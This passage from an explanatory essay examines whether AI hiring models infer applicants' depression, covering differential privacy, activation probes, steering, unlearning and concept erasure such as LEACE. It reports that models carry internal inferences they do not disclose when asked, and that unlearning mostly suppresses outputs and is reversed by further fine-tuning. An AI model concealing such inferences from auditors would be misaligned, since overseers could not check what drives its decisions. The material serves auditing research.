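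Other kinds of equality don't force this minimum error. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019), a follow-up, considers equal error rates, which a perfect predictor satisfies even when the groups differ. An employer could also aim for equal pass rates among the applicants who would do the job well, which seems closer to the ADA because the law protects qualified people. But these alternatives let a decision reveal something about whether an applicant has the condition. In the example with 60% and 50%, a perfect system would reject 40% of applicants without depression and 50% of those with it, so a rejection would raise the probability of depression from 10% to about 12%. That small increase seems acceptable if the system judges every applicant correctly.

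### Why no useful release can prevent every inference

In 1977, the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that access to a database should not let anybody learn anything about a person that they couldn't have learned without it. *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases* (Dwork and Naor, 2010) proved that a useful database can't generally meet this standard.

They illustrate the problem with the height of the radio presenter Terry Gross. Suppose her exact height is a secret, and someone knows only that she is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. If a database publishes the average heights of women of different nationalities, that person can work out her height, whether or not she is in the database.

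The general proof uses encryption. Suppose a hospital publishes statistics that nobody could have guessed in advance. Someone with access to the hospital's records uses the statistics to generate a random-looking key, then encrypts a secret about a patient with it. The encrypted message looks like noise to anyone who hasn't seen the statistics, but anyone with both the message and the statistics can decode it. Adding random errors to the statistics doesn't prevent this if the statistics stay accurate enough to be useful, because the encryption can be designed to tolerate small errors.

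Dwork and Naor accept that this adversary is "arguably contrived", and they don't conclude that people should give up on privacy. But the same thing happens in hiring without any cipher. If researchers publish a finding that long career gaps are twice as common among people who have had depression, a manager can combine it with an applicant's CV to infer that the applicant is more likely to have had depression. The applicant needn't have taken part in the research, and the researchers could have prevented the inference only by not sharing the finding.

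So a vendor can't promise non-disclosure for every possible K. The promise is meaningful only if the vendor states what it assumes the observer already knows.

### What differential privacy promises

Differential privacy replaces Dalenius's standard with a promise about the effect of one person's data. Let M be a procedure that publishes something about a dataset and includes some randomness. M is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets X₁ and X₂ that differ by one person's record, and any set S of possible results,

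P(M(X₁) is in S) ≤ exp(ε) × P(M(X₂) is in S)

A smaller ε gives a stronger privacy guarantee. If ε is 0.1, including one person's record makes any result at most about 10.5% more likely, because exp(0.1) is about 1.105.

Suppose a company wants to publish how many of its staff have had depression. It can add random noise to the count, and for ε = 0.1 the published number would typically be off by about ten, which matters little if the true count is 2,000. If an outsider knows which of the other employees are in the count and thinks there is a 10% chance that the remaining one is too, the published number can raise that estimate to at most 10.9%.

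The protection weakens for groups. The factor for c people is exp(cε), or about 148 for 50 people at the same ε. This is deliberate, since a statistic that didn't depend on large groups would be useless.

Differential privacy offers a much narrower guarantee than it may seem to. NIST, the US standards agency, describes it as measuring the risk to people "when their information appears in a dataset". If a vendor uses it to train a screening system on past employees' records, it protects those employees but not a new applicant, whose information isn't in the dataset. The system can still learn that employment gaps are associated with depression and apply that pattern to her. Differential privacy is meant to allow this kind of learning. Datta and colleagues add that it doesn't limit which facts about a person an organisation uses.

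If a vendor tried to protect an applicant by treating her application as the dataset and making the decision itself differentially private, the decision could hardly depend on anything she wrote. With ε = 0.1, if the strongest applicant had a 50% chance of passing, an applicant with a blank CV would have at least a 45% chance.

### Is inference a privacy violation at all?

Some developers of differential privacy think that inference from population patterns doesn't violate anyone's privacy. After the US Census Bureau adopted differential privacy for the 2020 census, Kenny and colleagues tested in a working paper whether they could still use the new data to predict people's ethnicity from their surname and address. Using records of about 5.8 million registered voters in North Carolina, they found that the predictions were as accurate as before, and concluded that the new system may not protect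 privacy for everyone.

In *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*, Bun, Desfontaines, Dwork and colleagues (2021) replied that this was a mistake. Medical research has shown that smoking causes cancer, so anyone who learns that a 40-year-old man smokes can conclude that his risk is higher. The research didn't violate his privacy, and may have finished before he was born. To say otherwise, they write, "is to define science to be a privacy attack". In their view, a prediction of someone's ethnicity is a fact about names and places, and it changes if the person moves across the country. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) similarly argues that methods that compare what an observer believes before and after a release count every general discovery as a violation.

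Others think this definition leaves out a real harm. Han and Wang point out in *Sensitive Disclosures under Differential Privacy Guarantees* that differential privacy is based on the assumption that learning about one person from other people's records is acceptable, even though an accurate inference of this kind can disclose private information. Huang and colleagues count any inference of a sensitive attribute by the recipient as a violation, because nobody can undo the inference once the recipient has made it.

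Bun and colleagues are right about the Census Bureau. If publishing a correlation violated the privacy of everyone it applies to, researchers could hardly study depression. But their argument works less well for an employer that applies the correlation to a named applicant and keeps the result. The employer may have done something wrong even though the researcher who published the correlation has not, because an estimate that a particular woman has probably had depression is about her, whatever data it came from. She can't escape it by moving house, because the gap in her work history remains and every employer that reads her CV can draw the same inference.

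Wachter and Mittelstadt, in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), propose regulating this step. They argue that European data protection law gives people some control over how their data is collected but very little over how organisations evaluate it, and they call inferences "economy class" personal data. The Oxford Internet Institute's summary of their article (2018) gives susceptibility to depression, inferred from Facebook and Twitter use, as an example. The EU's Court of Justice has since narrowed the gap by treating data that indirectly reveals someone's health as sensitive, but it hasn't created the right they propose.

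The proposed right would apply to "high-risk" inferences: those that invade privacy or damage someone's reputation, and those that are hard to verify but affect important decisions. Before using such inferences on a large scale, an organisation would have to explain why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference, why the inference is relevant and acceptable for its purpose, and whether the data and methods are accurate and reliable. It would also have to disclose how far it relies on proxies for sensitive traits. A former German law on credit scoring is a partial precedent, as it required companies to use sound statistical methods and to tell people if their address was used.

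A person could then challenge an inference. If the inference could be checked, such as whether she owns her home, she could prove it wrong and have it corrected. If it were a prediction, such as whether she will default on a loan, she could only object and offer more information, and the organisation could keep its view. Wachter and Mittelstadt accept this limit because they don't want to take decisions away from private companies. They also expect companies to resist disclosure by claiming that their models are trade secrets.

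An employer that openly estimated applicants' depression from their CVs would struggle to justify it under this proposal. It would have to explain why a past illness matters for the job, and the research on everyday text suggests that most of the people it flagged wouldn't have the condition. That is a good reason to support the proposal, but the proposal would do less about a language model that infers depression without being instructed to. The employer can't justify or disclose an inference it doesn't know its software is drawing, and the applicant can't challenge it, until someone looks inside the model and finds it.

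## What can probing a model show?

The usual way to look for such an inference is to train a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts an attribute from a model's internal activations. If a probe for depression works, the activations contain information about who has had depression. This doesn't show that the model's ratings depend on that information. If the probe fails, the activations may still contain the information.

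### How to build a probe

Suppose an auditor recruits 1,000 volunteers, half of whom have had depression, and each of them supplies a cover letter. The auditor runs every letter through the screening model and records the activations at one layer, taking either the vector for the last token or the average over all tokens. Each letter becomes a list of several thousand numbers, h. Using 800 of the letters, the auditor trains a linear classifier by looking for the weights w and the constant b that make

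P(depression | h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

match the volunteers' known histories as closely as possible. Here w·h is a weighted sum of the numbers in h. The auditor then checks how well the classifier does on the other 200 letters, and repeats the procedure at other layers, because some layers may be easier to read than others.

A probe's accuracy is informative only when it is measured on letters that were not used to train the probe. One layer of Google's Gemma 3 27B produces 5,376 numbers per token, and a linear classifier with that many weights can almost always fit 800 letters perfectly, even if the auditor labelled them at random.

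The new letters also have to come from new people, or the probe may be identifying writers from its training data. *Early Linguistic Pattern of Anxiety from Social Media Using Interpretable Linguistic Features* (2026) took this precaution, although it classified Reddit posts by features of the text rather than by activations. It also tested whether the classifier depended on the names of disorders. Using only features of self-reference, such as the word "I", the classifier still achieved an F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) of 87%. Keywords are therefore unlikely to explain the result, but topic still could, since most people write "I" more often when they discuss a personal problem.

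### Memorised words and topics

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to measure how much a probe can achieve by memorising. The probes predicted each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of an early language model called ELMo. For the *control task*, Hewitt and Liang gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, so that "dog" might always count as a preposition. ELMo can't have learned these labels, so a probe can predict them only by memorising which word has which label. A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

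A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The network's high accuracy on the real task was therefore much weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the random labels in a control task don't resemble real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but in the control task it always has the same label, so the best possible probe just memorises a list. This fairly describes what a control task measures, so a good score on one doesn't rule out other problems.

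*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how AI models work internally, goes too far in treating high selectivity as a sign that the model encodes the property. Suppose the auditor had taken texts by people with depression from a support forum and the comparison texts from a cooking forum. A probe could be accurate and selective by distinguishing therapy from recipes, yet have learned nothing about anyone's health. To guard against this, the auditor could train the probe on letters for office jobs and test it on letters for warehouse jobs, keeping the mix of topics the same in both groups of volunteers.

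### What probes have found about chatbot users

Most research on what models infer about people concerns chatbots. An early paper, *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024), introduced TalkTuner, a chatbot with a panel that displayed the model's apparent estimate of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. The researchers couldn't find real conversations labelled with these facts, so they had language models play the users. On conversations not used to train the probes, the best probes identified the assigned gender with 94% accuracy and the assigned age with up to 98%.

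All of these attributes were simulated. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) point out that in such conversations the attribute mostly shows up through stereotypes in the model that wrote them. They used templates instead, to control exactly what a simulated user said. They trained probes on one-sentence introductions, some of which stated the user's age, gender, race or class, then tested the probes on conversations in which the user stated none of these attributes but mentioned stereotyped foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits.

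When the user mentioned things like miso soup, the probe on Gemma 2 predicted "Asian" in 98.8% of conversations, compared with 7.4% when the topics were neutral. For Llama 3.1, the figure was 24.6%, compared with zero for neutral topics. But when the user asked the models directly about the attribute, they named the stereotyped group at most 2% of the time, so an auditor who only asked the models what they had inferred would have found almost no sign of these inferences.

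*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) found a similar gap after adding a pattern associated with pain to several models' activations. The models did not report being in pain, although a probe could distinguish pain from sadness with at least 98% accuracy just before they answered.

Probes can also give wrong results on text that differs from their training data. Even in neutral conversations, Neplenbroek's probes for Llama and Gemma tended to classify the user as a child. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested probes trained on prompts that contained an explicit statement or a stereotyped cue about the user. These probes had F1 scores of 0.98 to 0.99 on similar prompts, but only 0.39 to 0.43 on natural conversations. Probes trained on natural conversations scored 0.70 to 0.72 on them.

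Holmov and colleagues labeled the natural conversations by asking the model multiple-choice questions about the user. The 13 attributes included the user's emotional state, with options such as stressed and sad. These labels are the model's guesses, so they don't show whether a user was actually stressed. But for an audit of hiring software, the model's guess may be the more useful target, given the ADA's "regarded as" rule.

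What a probe finds also depends on the prompt its builders used, as *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) argues. Chen and colleagues added a sentence beginning "I think the age of this user is", which encourages the model to guess, and read the activations at the end of that sentence. An auditor should instead read the activations while the model is working from the employer's actual instructions, because otherwise the probe may find an inference that the model makes only when asked.

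### Distress, depression and personality

The best evidence from real people comes from Onysk and Huys (2025), in *Metareasoning constraints couple narratives, affect and cognition*. About 700 people in the UK wrote answers to eight questions about symptoms such as low mood and tiredness, then filled in standard questionnaires, including the PHQ-9 for depression. The researchers trained a network, somewhat more complex than a linear probe, to predict each PHQ-9 answer from a language model's activations. For people it hadn't been trained on, its predictions generally correlated with the real answers at 0.6 or higher.

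A correlation of 0.6 accounts for 36% of the variation, far more than the 2.5% that Kelley and colleagues explained by counting words in tweets. But these participants had been asked to describe their symptoms. Onysk and Huys suggest that data like theirs indicate the upper limit of what anyone could learn from less direct text, and a cover letter is much less direct.

*Interpretable Symptom Vectors for Depression in a Large Language Model* (Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) looked for depression in texts rather than in people. The researchers averaged Gemma 3's activations for descriptions of symptoms from clinical questionnaires and manuals, and subtracted the average for nine cheerful passages. They used the difference to score 423 new passages about depression, taken from a memoir, a textbook and Reddit, and 423 descriptions of happy moments. The score separated the two groups with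 an AUC of 0.789, but the researchers say it is not reliable for a single passage. The two happy moments that scored highest for depression were a sore throat clearing up and a shopping trip, so the score may partly reflect how cheerful a text is.

Zhu and colleagues also found that formatting can easily mislead this kind of analysis. In a pilot, the model's activations separated one source from all the others because it was written as bullet points. The researchers then had another language model rewrite every text in the third person. This made the comparison fairer but also removed the word "I", one of the clues that studies of everyday writing have relied on.

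Probes can miss people who express themselves indirectly. *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models* (2026) trained linear probes on two sets of social media posts. In one set, the self-harm posts that the best probes missed mostly used figurative language, referred to pop culture, or had a legal or news context. The probes also made errors on posts that had crisis vocabulary but no sign of the writer's own distress. A job applicant who is hiding an illness will probably be even less direct.

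*Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) used simulated personality scores, which came from having Llama 3.3 fill in a Big Five questionnaire as each of 406 characters from films, games and other media. The researchers write that they would ideally have given the questionnaire to people. Their probes can show how a model represents a fictional character's extraversion, but not whether it can estimate an applicant's extraversion.

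None of these studies trained a probe on text that people with confirmed diagnoses wrote about topics other than their mental health, and an audit of hiring software would need such a probe.

### Information that a model doesn't use

A model's activations can contain information that has no effect on its output. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) trained models on tasks that did or didn't require a particular grammatical property and found that probes could detect the property about equally well in both cases.

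To test whether a model uses the information a probe finds, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the output changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues did this with the language model BERT in *Amnesic Probing* (2020). They trained a probe to detect a grammatical property, removed the directions in the activations that the probe relied on, and repeated this until linear probes did little better than always guessing the most common answer. Then they measured how well BERT could still predict words. Because any change to the activations might worsen BERT's predictions, they also removed the same number of random directions as a comparison.

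| Property | Probe accuracy | Word prediction before | After removing the property | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85% | 94% | 94% | 94% |
| Part of speech | 90% | 94% | 12% | 56% |
| Grammatical relation | 76% | 94% | 7% | 12% |

The probe could identify the start of a phrase quite well, but removing this information made no difference to BERT's predictions. Part of speech clearly mattered. The result for grammatical relations is less clear, because removing random directions hurt the predictions almost as much as removing that information did.

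In a hiring audit, the equivalent would be to take the direction w that a depression probe found, scaled to length 1, and replace an applicant's activations h with

h′ = h − (w·h)w

The model then continues from h′, and the auditor compares the two ratings. If removing w raises the ratings of applicants with signs of depression, and removing random directions doesn't, the model probably used information in w. That information might be the career gap itself rather than an estimate of depression, since the two are correlated and the probe may have combined them. The auditor could check this by also testing applicants whose letters explain the gap, as in a counterfactual audit. If removing w doesn't change the ratings, the model may still have used the information at an earlier layer or stored it elsewhere as well.

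Other experiments use *steering*, which adds to a direction instead of removing it. When Chen and colleagues changed TalkTuner's estimate of the user to low socioeconomic status, the chatbot said there were no direct flights to Hawaii, although it had earlier suggested some. The probes that read attributes best were not the best for steering. Steering can also have side effects. Holmov and colleagues changed 78% of one model's answers about the targeted attribute, compared with 13% for a random direction, but also changed 37% of its answers about other attributes.

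Steering shows that a model can respond to a direction, but not that it does so with ordinary inputs. Removing the direction tests this more directly. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (Yan, Wu and Le, 2026) compared pairs of simulated conversations that differed only in whether the user gave indirect cues about race, gender or age. The more the cues changed a model's activations, the more they tended to change the films it recommended, with a correlation of up to 0.87. For some models and attributes, removing the direction associated with a cue reduced the cue's influence, often more than telling the model to ignore demographics did.

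The most relevant evidence on hiring is about race and gender. When Karvonen and Marks neutralised the directions associated with these traits, differences in interview rates fell from as much as 12 percentage points to less than 2.5, and usually less than 1. Nobody seems to have run the same test for a psychiatric condition.

### Why a failed probe proves little

In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) showed that a classifier's failure to predict an attribute can be misleading. They trained a network to predict whether a tweet was positive or negative. As in Zhao and Gordon's experiment, they trained it against an adversary, a second network that tried to predict the author's race from the first network's internal representation. The training seemed to work, since the adversary's accuracy fell to 49.0%, close to the 50% expected from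 guessing.

They then froze the first network and trained a new classifier on its representations, using the same design as the adversary. The new classifier predicted race with 56.0% accuracy on the same tweets, and 59.7% on tweets that neither network had seen. Without adversarial training, the figure had been 64.5%. For the other combinations of task and attribute, which covered race, gender and age, new classifiers scored between 57% and 63%. Using five adversaries at once reduced the 56.0% to 54.8%, but no method removed the information completely.

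The race labels were estimated from each author's location and words, so the experiment shows that information about dialect survived, rather than race as such. The lesson about failed classifiers still holds. An adversary has to adapt to a network that is being trained to defeat it, while a classifier trained afterwards learns from a fixed network.

Even an accuracy of 56% can be a privacy risk, because predictions from many tweets can be combined. If the classifier's mistakes on different tweets were independent, a majority vote over 101 tweets by the same person would be right about 89% of the time. In practice the mistakes would be correlated, so the gain would be smaller.

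A probe can also fail because it is too simple. Suppose a model represents depression by whether two numbers in its activations have the same sign, and each number is equally likely to be positive or negative in people with and without depression. The auditor's linear classifier would learn to ignore both numbers, while a small neural network could use them to identify depression perfectly. But Hewitt and Liang found that more powerful probes also memorise more. An auditor should therefore start with a simple probe to show that information is present, and try the strongest probes available to rule it out.

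How much a failed probe shows depends on the amount of data. If the auditor's probe classified 52% of the 200 test letters correctly, its true accuracy could be anywhere from about 45% to 59%. No number of failed probes can guarantee that the information is absent from the model.

### A probe is also a detector

To build a probe for depression, the auditor needs texts from people whose psychiatric history is known. In practice, these are volunteers or patients who agree to share their medical records. The auditor can avoid the need for health data by using a model's own guesses as labels, as in Holmov's study, but then can't tell whether the activations identify people who have the condition.

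A probe trained on either kind of label is a tool for estimating people's mental health. It consists of a few thousand weights, and anyone with access to the model's activations could run it on any application. A vendor that used it on real applicants would have trouble denying that this was a medical examination, because the probe's designers meant it to reveal a psychiatric condition. Zhu and colleagues warn that such detectors raise questions about consent, false positives and surveillance, and Holmov and colleagues say that nobody should use their method to make decisions about individuals.

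A probe on cover letters would also often be wrong. Under the same assumptions as in the earlier examples, if it matched Zhu's AUC of 0.789, about four in five of the people it flagged would not have depression.

An independent auditor could reduce these risks by testing the model only on volunteers, withholding the probe's weights from the vendor and the employer, and deleting them afterwards. But the self-harm study trained probes on as few as 400 posts, so anyone with access to the model and a similar collection of labelled texts could build another probe.

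## What can unlearning and concept erasure guarantee?

If an auditor finds information about depression in a screening model's activations, the vendor may promise to remove it. *Unlearning* changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it lacked certain data, knowledge or abilities. *Concept erasure* changes the model's internal representations so that a specified type of classifier can no longer detect an attribute in them. Unlearning can come with a proof that particular records no longer affect a model, but this does little for a job applicant whose records were never used to train it. Concept erasure has a mathematical guarantee, though a narrow one, and a related technique has nearly eliminated racial gaps in hiring experiments.

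### Records, subjects and abilities

People who ask for a model to forget may want to remove specific data, knowledge of a subject, or an ability. A former patient may want a developer to remove her medical records. A developer may want to remove a model's knowledge of a subject. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026), for example, tests unlearning on topics that include the Salem witch trials and Steve Jobs's medical history. A vendor that promises its software can't infer mental health would have to remove the ability to make that inference.

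Records are the easiest to define, because someone can list them. It is harder to decide what counts as part of a subject. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) uses Spiderman as an example. A developer who deletes every copyrighted picture of him may leave in photographs of people dressed as him for Halloween. Deleting everything about spiders, comic books and the colours red and blue would probably work, but it would remove far more than anyone wanted.

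The ability to infer depression is even harder to remove, because the model doesn't learn it from any particular set of texts. The inference combines skills the model needs for other work, such as interpreting employment dates in a CV and recognising low mood in novels and emails. Even if a developer deleted every text that mentions depression, a user could describe the illness in the prompt and ask which applicants fit the description.

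Bogen and colleagues give a similar example about health. A developer removes one person's records and trains a new model on the remaining data, which covers people similar to her. A user then enters her address and a few demographic details, and the model correctly infers something about her health from what it learned about the others.

A more hopeful report, written for the 2024 AI summit in Seoul and quoted by Bogen and colleagues, predicts that unlearning will help remove "certain undesirable capabilities", such as helping people make chemical weapons. That is more plausible for weapons than for inferring depression, because making a weapon takes specialised facts that most users never need, while guessing that the writer of a sad letter is sad takes almost no specialised knowledge.

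### What each unlearning method can prove

The most reliable way to unlearn records is to delete them and train a new model from scratch. The deleted records can't have affected the new model's weights, because it was never trained on them. But retraining a large language model for every deletion request is usually far too expensive. Some developers reduce the cost by organising training in advance so that they only have to repeat part of it after a deletion. This gives the same guarantee, but it doesn't work for a model that has already been trained in the ordinary way.

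Other methods adjust the existing weights and come with a proof that, under certain assumptions, the result is statistically similar to a retrained model. According to Bogen and colleagues, nearly all of these methods were developed for simpler systems such as classifiers, and they don't carry over easily to language models.

In practice, most unlearning of language models works by further training. Ordinary training changes the weights to make the training text more likely. *Gradient ascent* does the reverse for the text a developer wants to remove. Since this alone would soon ruin the model, the developer also trains it on text whose effects should stay. *UnlearningSoup* (2026) describes this balance, which in its simplest form means minimising

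−(loss on the text to forget) + λ × (loss on the text to retain)

where the loss measures how badly the model predicts a text, and λ sets how much the developer cares about preserving everything else. Some methods instead train the model to answer "I don't know", or to produce altered activations for text about the unwanted subject and its usual activations for everything else.

None of these methods comes with a proof that the knowledge is gone. Researchers evaluate them mainly by checking that the model no longer answers questions correctly. Bogen and colleagues therefore say that such methods suppress outputs rather than remove information, and that they are closer to training a model to behave well than to deletion.

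Even a proof of deletion would not help the applicant with the two-year gap. Her CV was probably not in the training data, so a model retrained without it could still infer from her application that she has probably been depressed. Differential privacy has the same limitation. Deletion is more useful when an employer has already stored that inference in a note, because the employer can erase the note like any other record.

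An experiment on images also suggests that much of the unwanted information can still be recovered after retraining. In *Do Vision Models Truly Forget?* (2026), a model retrained without the unwanted data still scored 83.3% on the paper's measure of how much information a linear probe could recover, and 86.7% when the probe was a small neural network. Since the retrained model never saw that data, the probes are presumably picking up general visual features it learned from other pictures.

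### Forgotten knowledge that comes back

A vendor's customers may fine-tune a screening model on their own data, so unlearning has to survive further training, and often it doesn't. In *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026), models treated with three common methods, including gradient ascent and "I don't know" training, rapidly recovered what they had lost when trained on the forgotten data again. The paper's own method resisted this better, but not as well as retraining from scratch. *BLADE* (2026) reports that unlearning by both its new method and a strong competitor weakened after a single further pass over the forgotten data.

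Testing unlearning by training a model on the forgotten facts is a little unfair, because this would teach them to any model. A model retrained without the facts gives a baseline, since it should learn them more slowly than a model that has only been taught to hide them. A stricter test leaves the forgotten facts out of the new training data, so any that return must still have been in the weights. *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) describes tests that fine-tune a model on some of the targeted facts and check whether others return. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that fine-tuning on separate, harmless data tends to bring forgotten content back.

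*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) offers an explanation for why further training can restore forgotten knowledge. A model's activations vary a lot in some directions and only slightly in others. Existing methods mostly change the directions with the most variation, and further training easily reverses those changes. When the researchers changed the directions with little variation instead, much less of the forgotten knowledge about biology and cybersecurity came back.

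This is real progress for removing knowledge of a subject, but it does less to prevent attribute inference, because a model keeps learning from ordinary text the pieces it needs to rebuild the inference. Fine-tuning on an employer's past hiring decisions might even reward the model for rebuilding it, if those decisions went against people with long employment gaps and gloomy cover letters.

### How LEACE erases an attribute

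Concept erasure edits the numbers that represent a particular application and doesn't try to change what the model knows. The best-known method with a mathematical guarantee is least-squares concept erasure, or LEACE (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023).

As before, h is the list of numbers that represents an application, and A is 1 if the applicant has had depression and 0 if she hasn't. LEACE changes h as little as possible, on average, while making every number in it uncorrelated with A. The covariance between the number hᵢ and A is

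Cov(hᵢ, A) = P(A = 1) × (average hᵢ among people with A = 1 − average hᵢ among everyone)

So the covariance is zero exactly when people with and without a history of depression have the same average. Belrose and colleagues proved that if this holds for every number in h, no linear classifier can predict A better than a constant guess, such as predicting a 20% chance for everyone. They also proved that if no linear classifier can do better, the averages must be equal.

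The proof relies on the fact that standard training penalises errors with a convex function, for which the penalty on an average prediction is never higher than the average of the penalties. Replacing each person's numbers with their group's average therefore can't make a linear classifier's score worse. If both groups have the same average, this replacement gives everyone identical numbers, so the classifier must make the same guess for everyone.

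Suppose four applicants each submit a cover letter, and a model represents each letter by two numbers. The first measures how gloomy the letter is, and the second measures how much longer or shorter it is than usual.

| Applicant | Has had depression | Before LEACE | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | (3, 3) | (2, 3) |
| Ben | Yes | (3, −3) | (2, −3) |
| Cara | No | (1, 1) | (2, 1) |
| Dan | No | (1, −1) | (2, −1) |

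Before the edit, Ana and Ben average (3, 0), and Cara and Dan average (1, 0). The covariance with depression is 0.5 × (3 − 2) = 0.5 for gloom and zero for length. LEACE sets everyone's gloom to the overall average of 2 and leaves length unchanged, so both groups now average (2, 0). A linear classifier trained on the edited numbers in the standard way would give all four applicants a 50% chance of having had depression.

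The example is simple because gloom and length are uncorrelated. In general, if δ is the difference between the two groups' averages, μ is the overall average and Σ is the table of covariances between the numbers in h, LEACE computes

r(h) = h − δ × [δᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ]

The fraction is a single number for each applicant that determines how much of the difference δ to subtract. For a yes-or-no attribute, LEACE therefore removes one direction from a representation that may have thousands of dimensions.

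### What a classifier can still recover

In the example, the simple nonlinear rule "depression if the letter is unusually long or unusually short" identifies Ana and Ben perfectly after the edit. Real symptoms can follow the same pattern, since some people with depression sleep far too little and others far too much. LEACE only equalises averages, and differences like these cancel out in an average.

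A linear rule can still be more accurate than guessing, because the theorem covers only convex measures and accuracy isn't one. An employer that labels everyone whose length score is above 2 as having had depression is right about three of the four applicants, whereas giving everyone the same label is right about two. If the employer rejects people by the same rule, it rejects half of those who have had depression and nobody else. LEACE guarantees equal average scores, but not equal rejection rates once an employer applies a cut-off.

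He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, measured how much this matters with photographs of faces. They took 85 pairs of attributes, such as smiling and high cheekbones, and used LEACE to erase one attribute in each pair across four image models. On the images used to fit the eraser, a linear probe had an AUC of exactly 0.5, as the theorem requires. On new faces, linear classifiers reached about 0.54 to 0.55, but small neural networks reached 0.86 to 0.90, so LEACE had left most of the information.

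Depression is barely detectable in a cover letter, unlike high cheekbones in a photograph, so there would be less information to recover in hiring. But if a vendor reports only that a linear probe failed after LEACE, that result was guaranteed, at least on the data used for fitting.

Belrose and colleagues' own experiment shows a different weakness. They erased gender from BERT's representations of short biographies and used the result to predict people's professions. Accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The classifier recognised members of a profession at different rates for women and men, and erasure cut the typical gap from 19.8 percentage points to 8.4. But when they refitted the classifier to the edited representations, accuracy rose to 78.1% and the gap rose to 15.8 points. A vendor that erases an attribute and then trains its scoring model on past decisions could lose much of the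 benefit in the same way.

### When the attribute is related to the job

Erasure has another problem if people with and without the attribute differ in what the system is meant to predict. He and colleagues proved that a linear score then can't be informative about the task while having the same average in both groups, both overall and among people with the same true outcome.

In the earlier example, 60% of applicants without depression and 50% of those with it would do the job well. Suppose a linear score gives people who would do well 10 points more than people who wouldn't. If equally good applicants always got the same score, the group without depression would average one point more, because more of them would do well. LEACE makes the two averages equal, so applicants with depression have to score one point higher than equally good applicants without it.

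A one-point loss may be acceptable, especially if the ten-point difference in performance comes partly from biased supervisors or missing accommodations. The loss is much larger when the associations are stronger. A study by He and colleagues used chest X-rays from a New Zealand hospital. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the sensitive attribute was a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a tube, so 88% of the images with a tube also showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of the others.

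LEACE reduced the AUC of a linear classifier for collapsed lungs from 0.91 to 0.73. Among patients with the same diagnosis, it reduced an attacker's AUC for detecting a chest tube only from 0.87 to 0.77. A hospital using LEACE would lose considerable diagnostic accuracy and still disclose information about who had been treated.

He and colleagues therefore proposed a version of LEACE that equalises averages separately among patients with and without a collapsed lung. It kept the AUC for diagnosis at 0.87 and hid the tube about as well as LEACE did. In hiring, this version would aim to treat equally good applicants equally, which seems closer to the ADA's protection of qualified people. But the vendor would need to know who has had depression and who would do the job well. It would also need enough people in each combination of the two. He and colleagues had only about 100 images showing a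 tube but no collapsed lung to fit that part of the edit.

A third method in the study made the tube easier to detect among patients with the same diagnosis than it was in the unedited data. The method subtracts from each image the average for patients with the same tube status, so the vendor has to know each person's status to apply it. That average mixes the effects of the tube with those of the illness, so subtracting it left a mark on the edited data.

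### How much could survive perfect erasure?

An ideal eraser would stop every classifier, linear or not, and preserve everything else. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives an upper limit on what it could preserve. If X is the original representation and Z is the edited one, and Z contains no information about A, then

I(Z; X) ≤ H(X | A)

The left side is the amount of information about the original that survives, and the right side is the uncertainty about the original that remains once A is known.

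A yes-or-no attribute accounts for at most one bit of information, so under this limit, up to 999 bits of a 1,000-bit representation might survive erasure. But an eraser may not be able to reach the limit for a given set of data, and the lost information may be important. For example, an employer might care more about whether an applicant has worked recently, which is one bit, than about the other 999. In the paper's controlled tests, existing methods either revealed a lot about the attribute or destroyed all the useful information.

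Researchers have since built better nonlinear erasers. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) showed that earlier nonlinear methods left gender partly recoverable. Its own method removes the attribute in repeated steps, so users can see how much useful information each step loses. The method preserved more useful information in representations from more capable language models, which seem to separate different kinds of information more. The method in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) instead lets the user choose how many dimensions to keep, and the attribute becomes steadily harder to recover as fewer are kept.

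*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) goes further and proves a guarantee for a method that uses two networks. The first is trained to compress a representation into a version that is independent of the attribute, and the second to rebuild the original from the compressed version plus the attribute. If the compressed version is truly independent and the reconstruction is perfect, no classifier of any kind can recover the attribute from the compressed version, and nothing else has been lost. Training may not reach this ideal, but on the biographies the method removed gender with less damage to profession prediction than competing methods.

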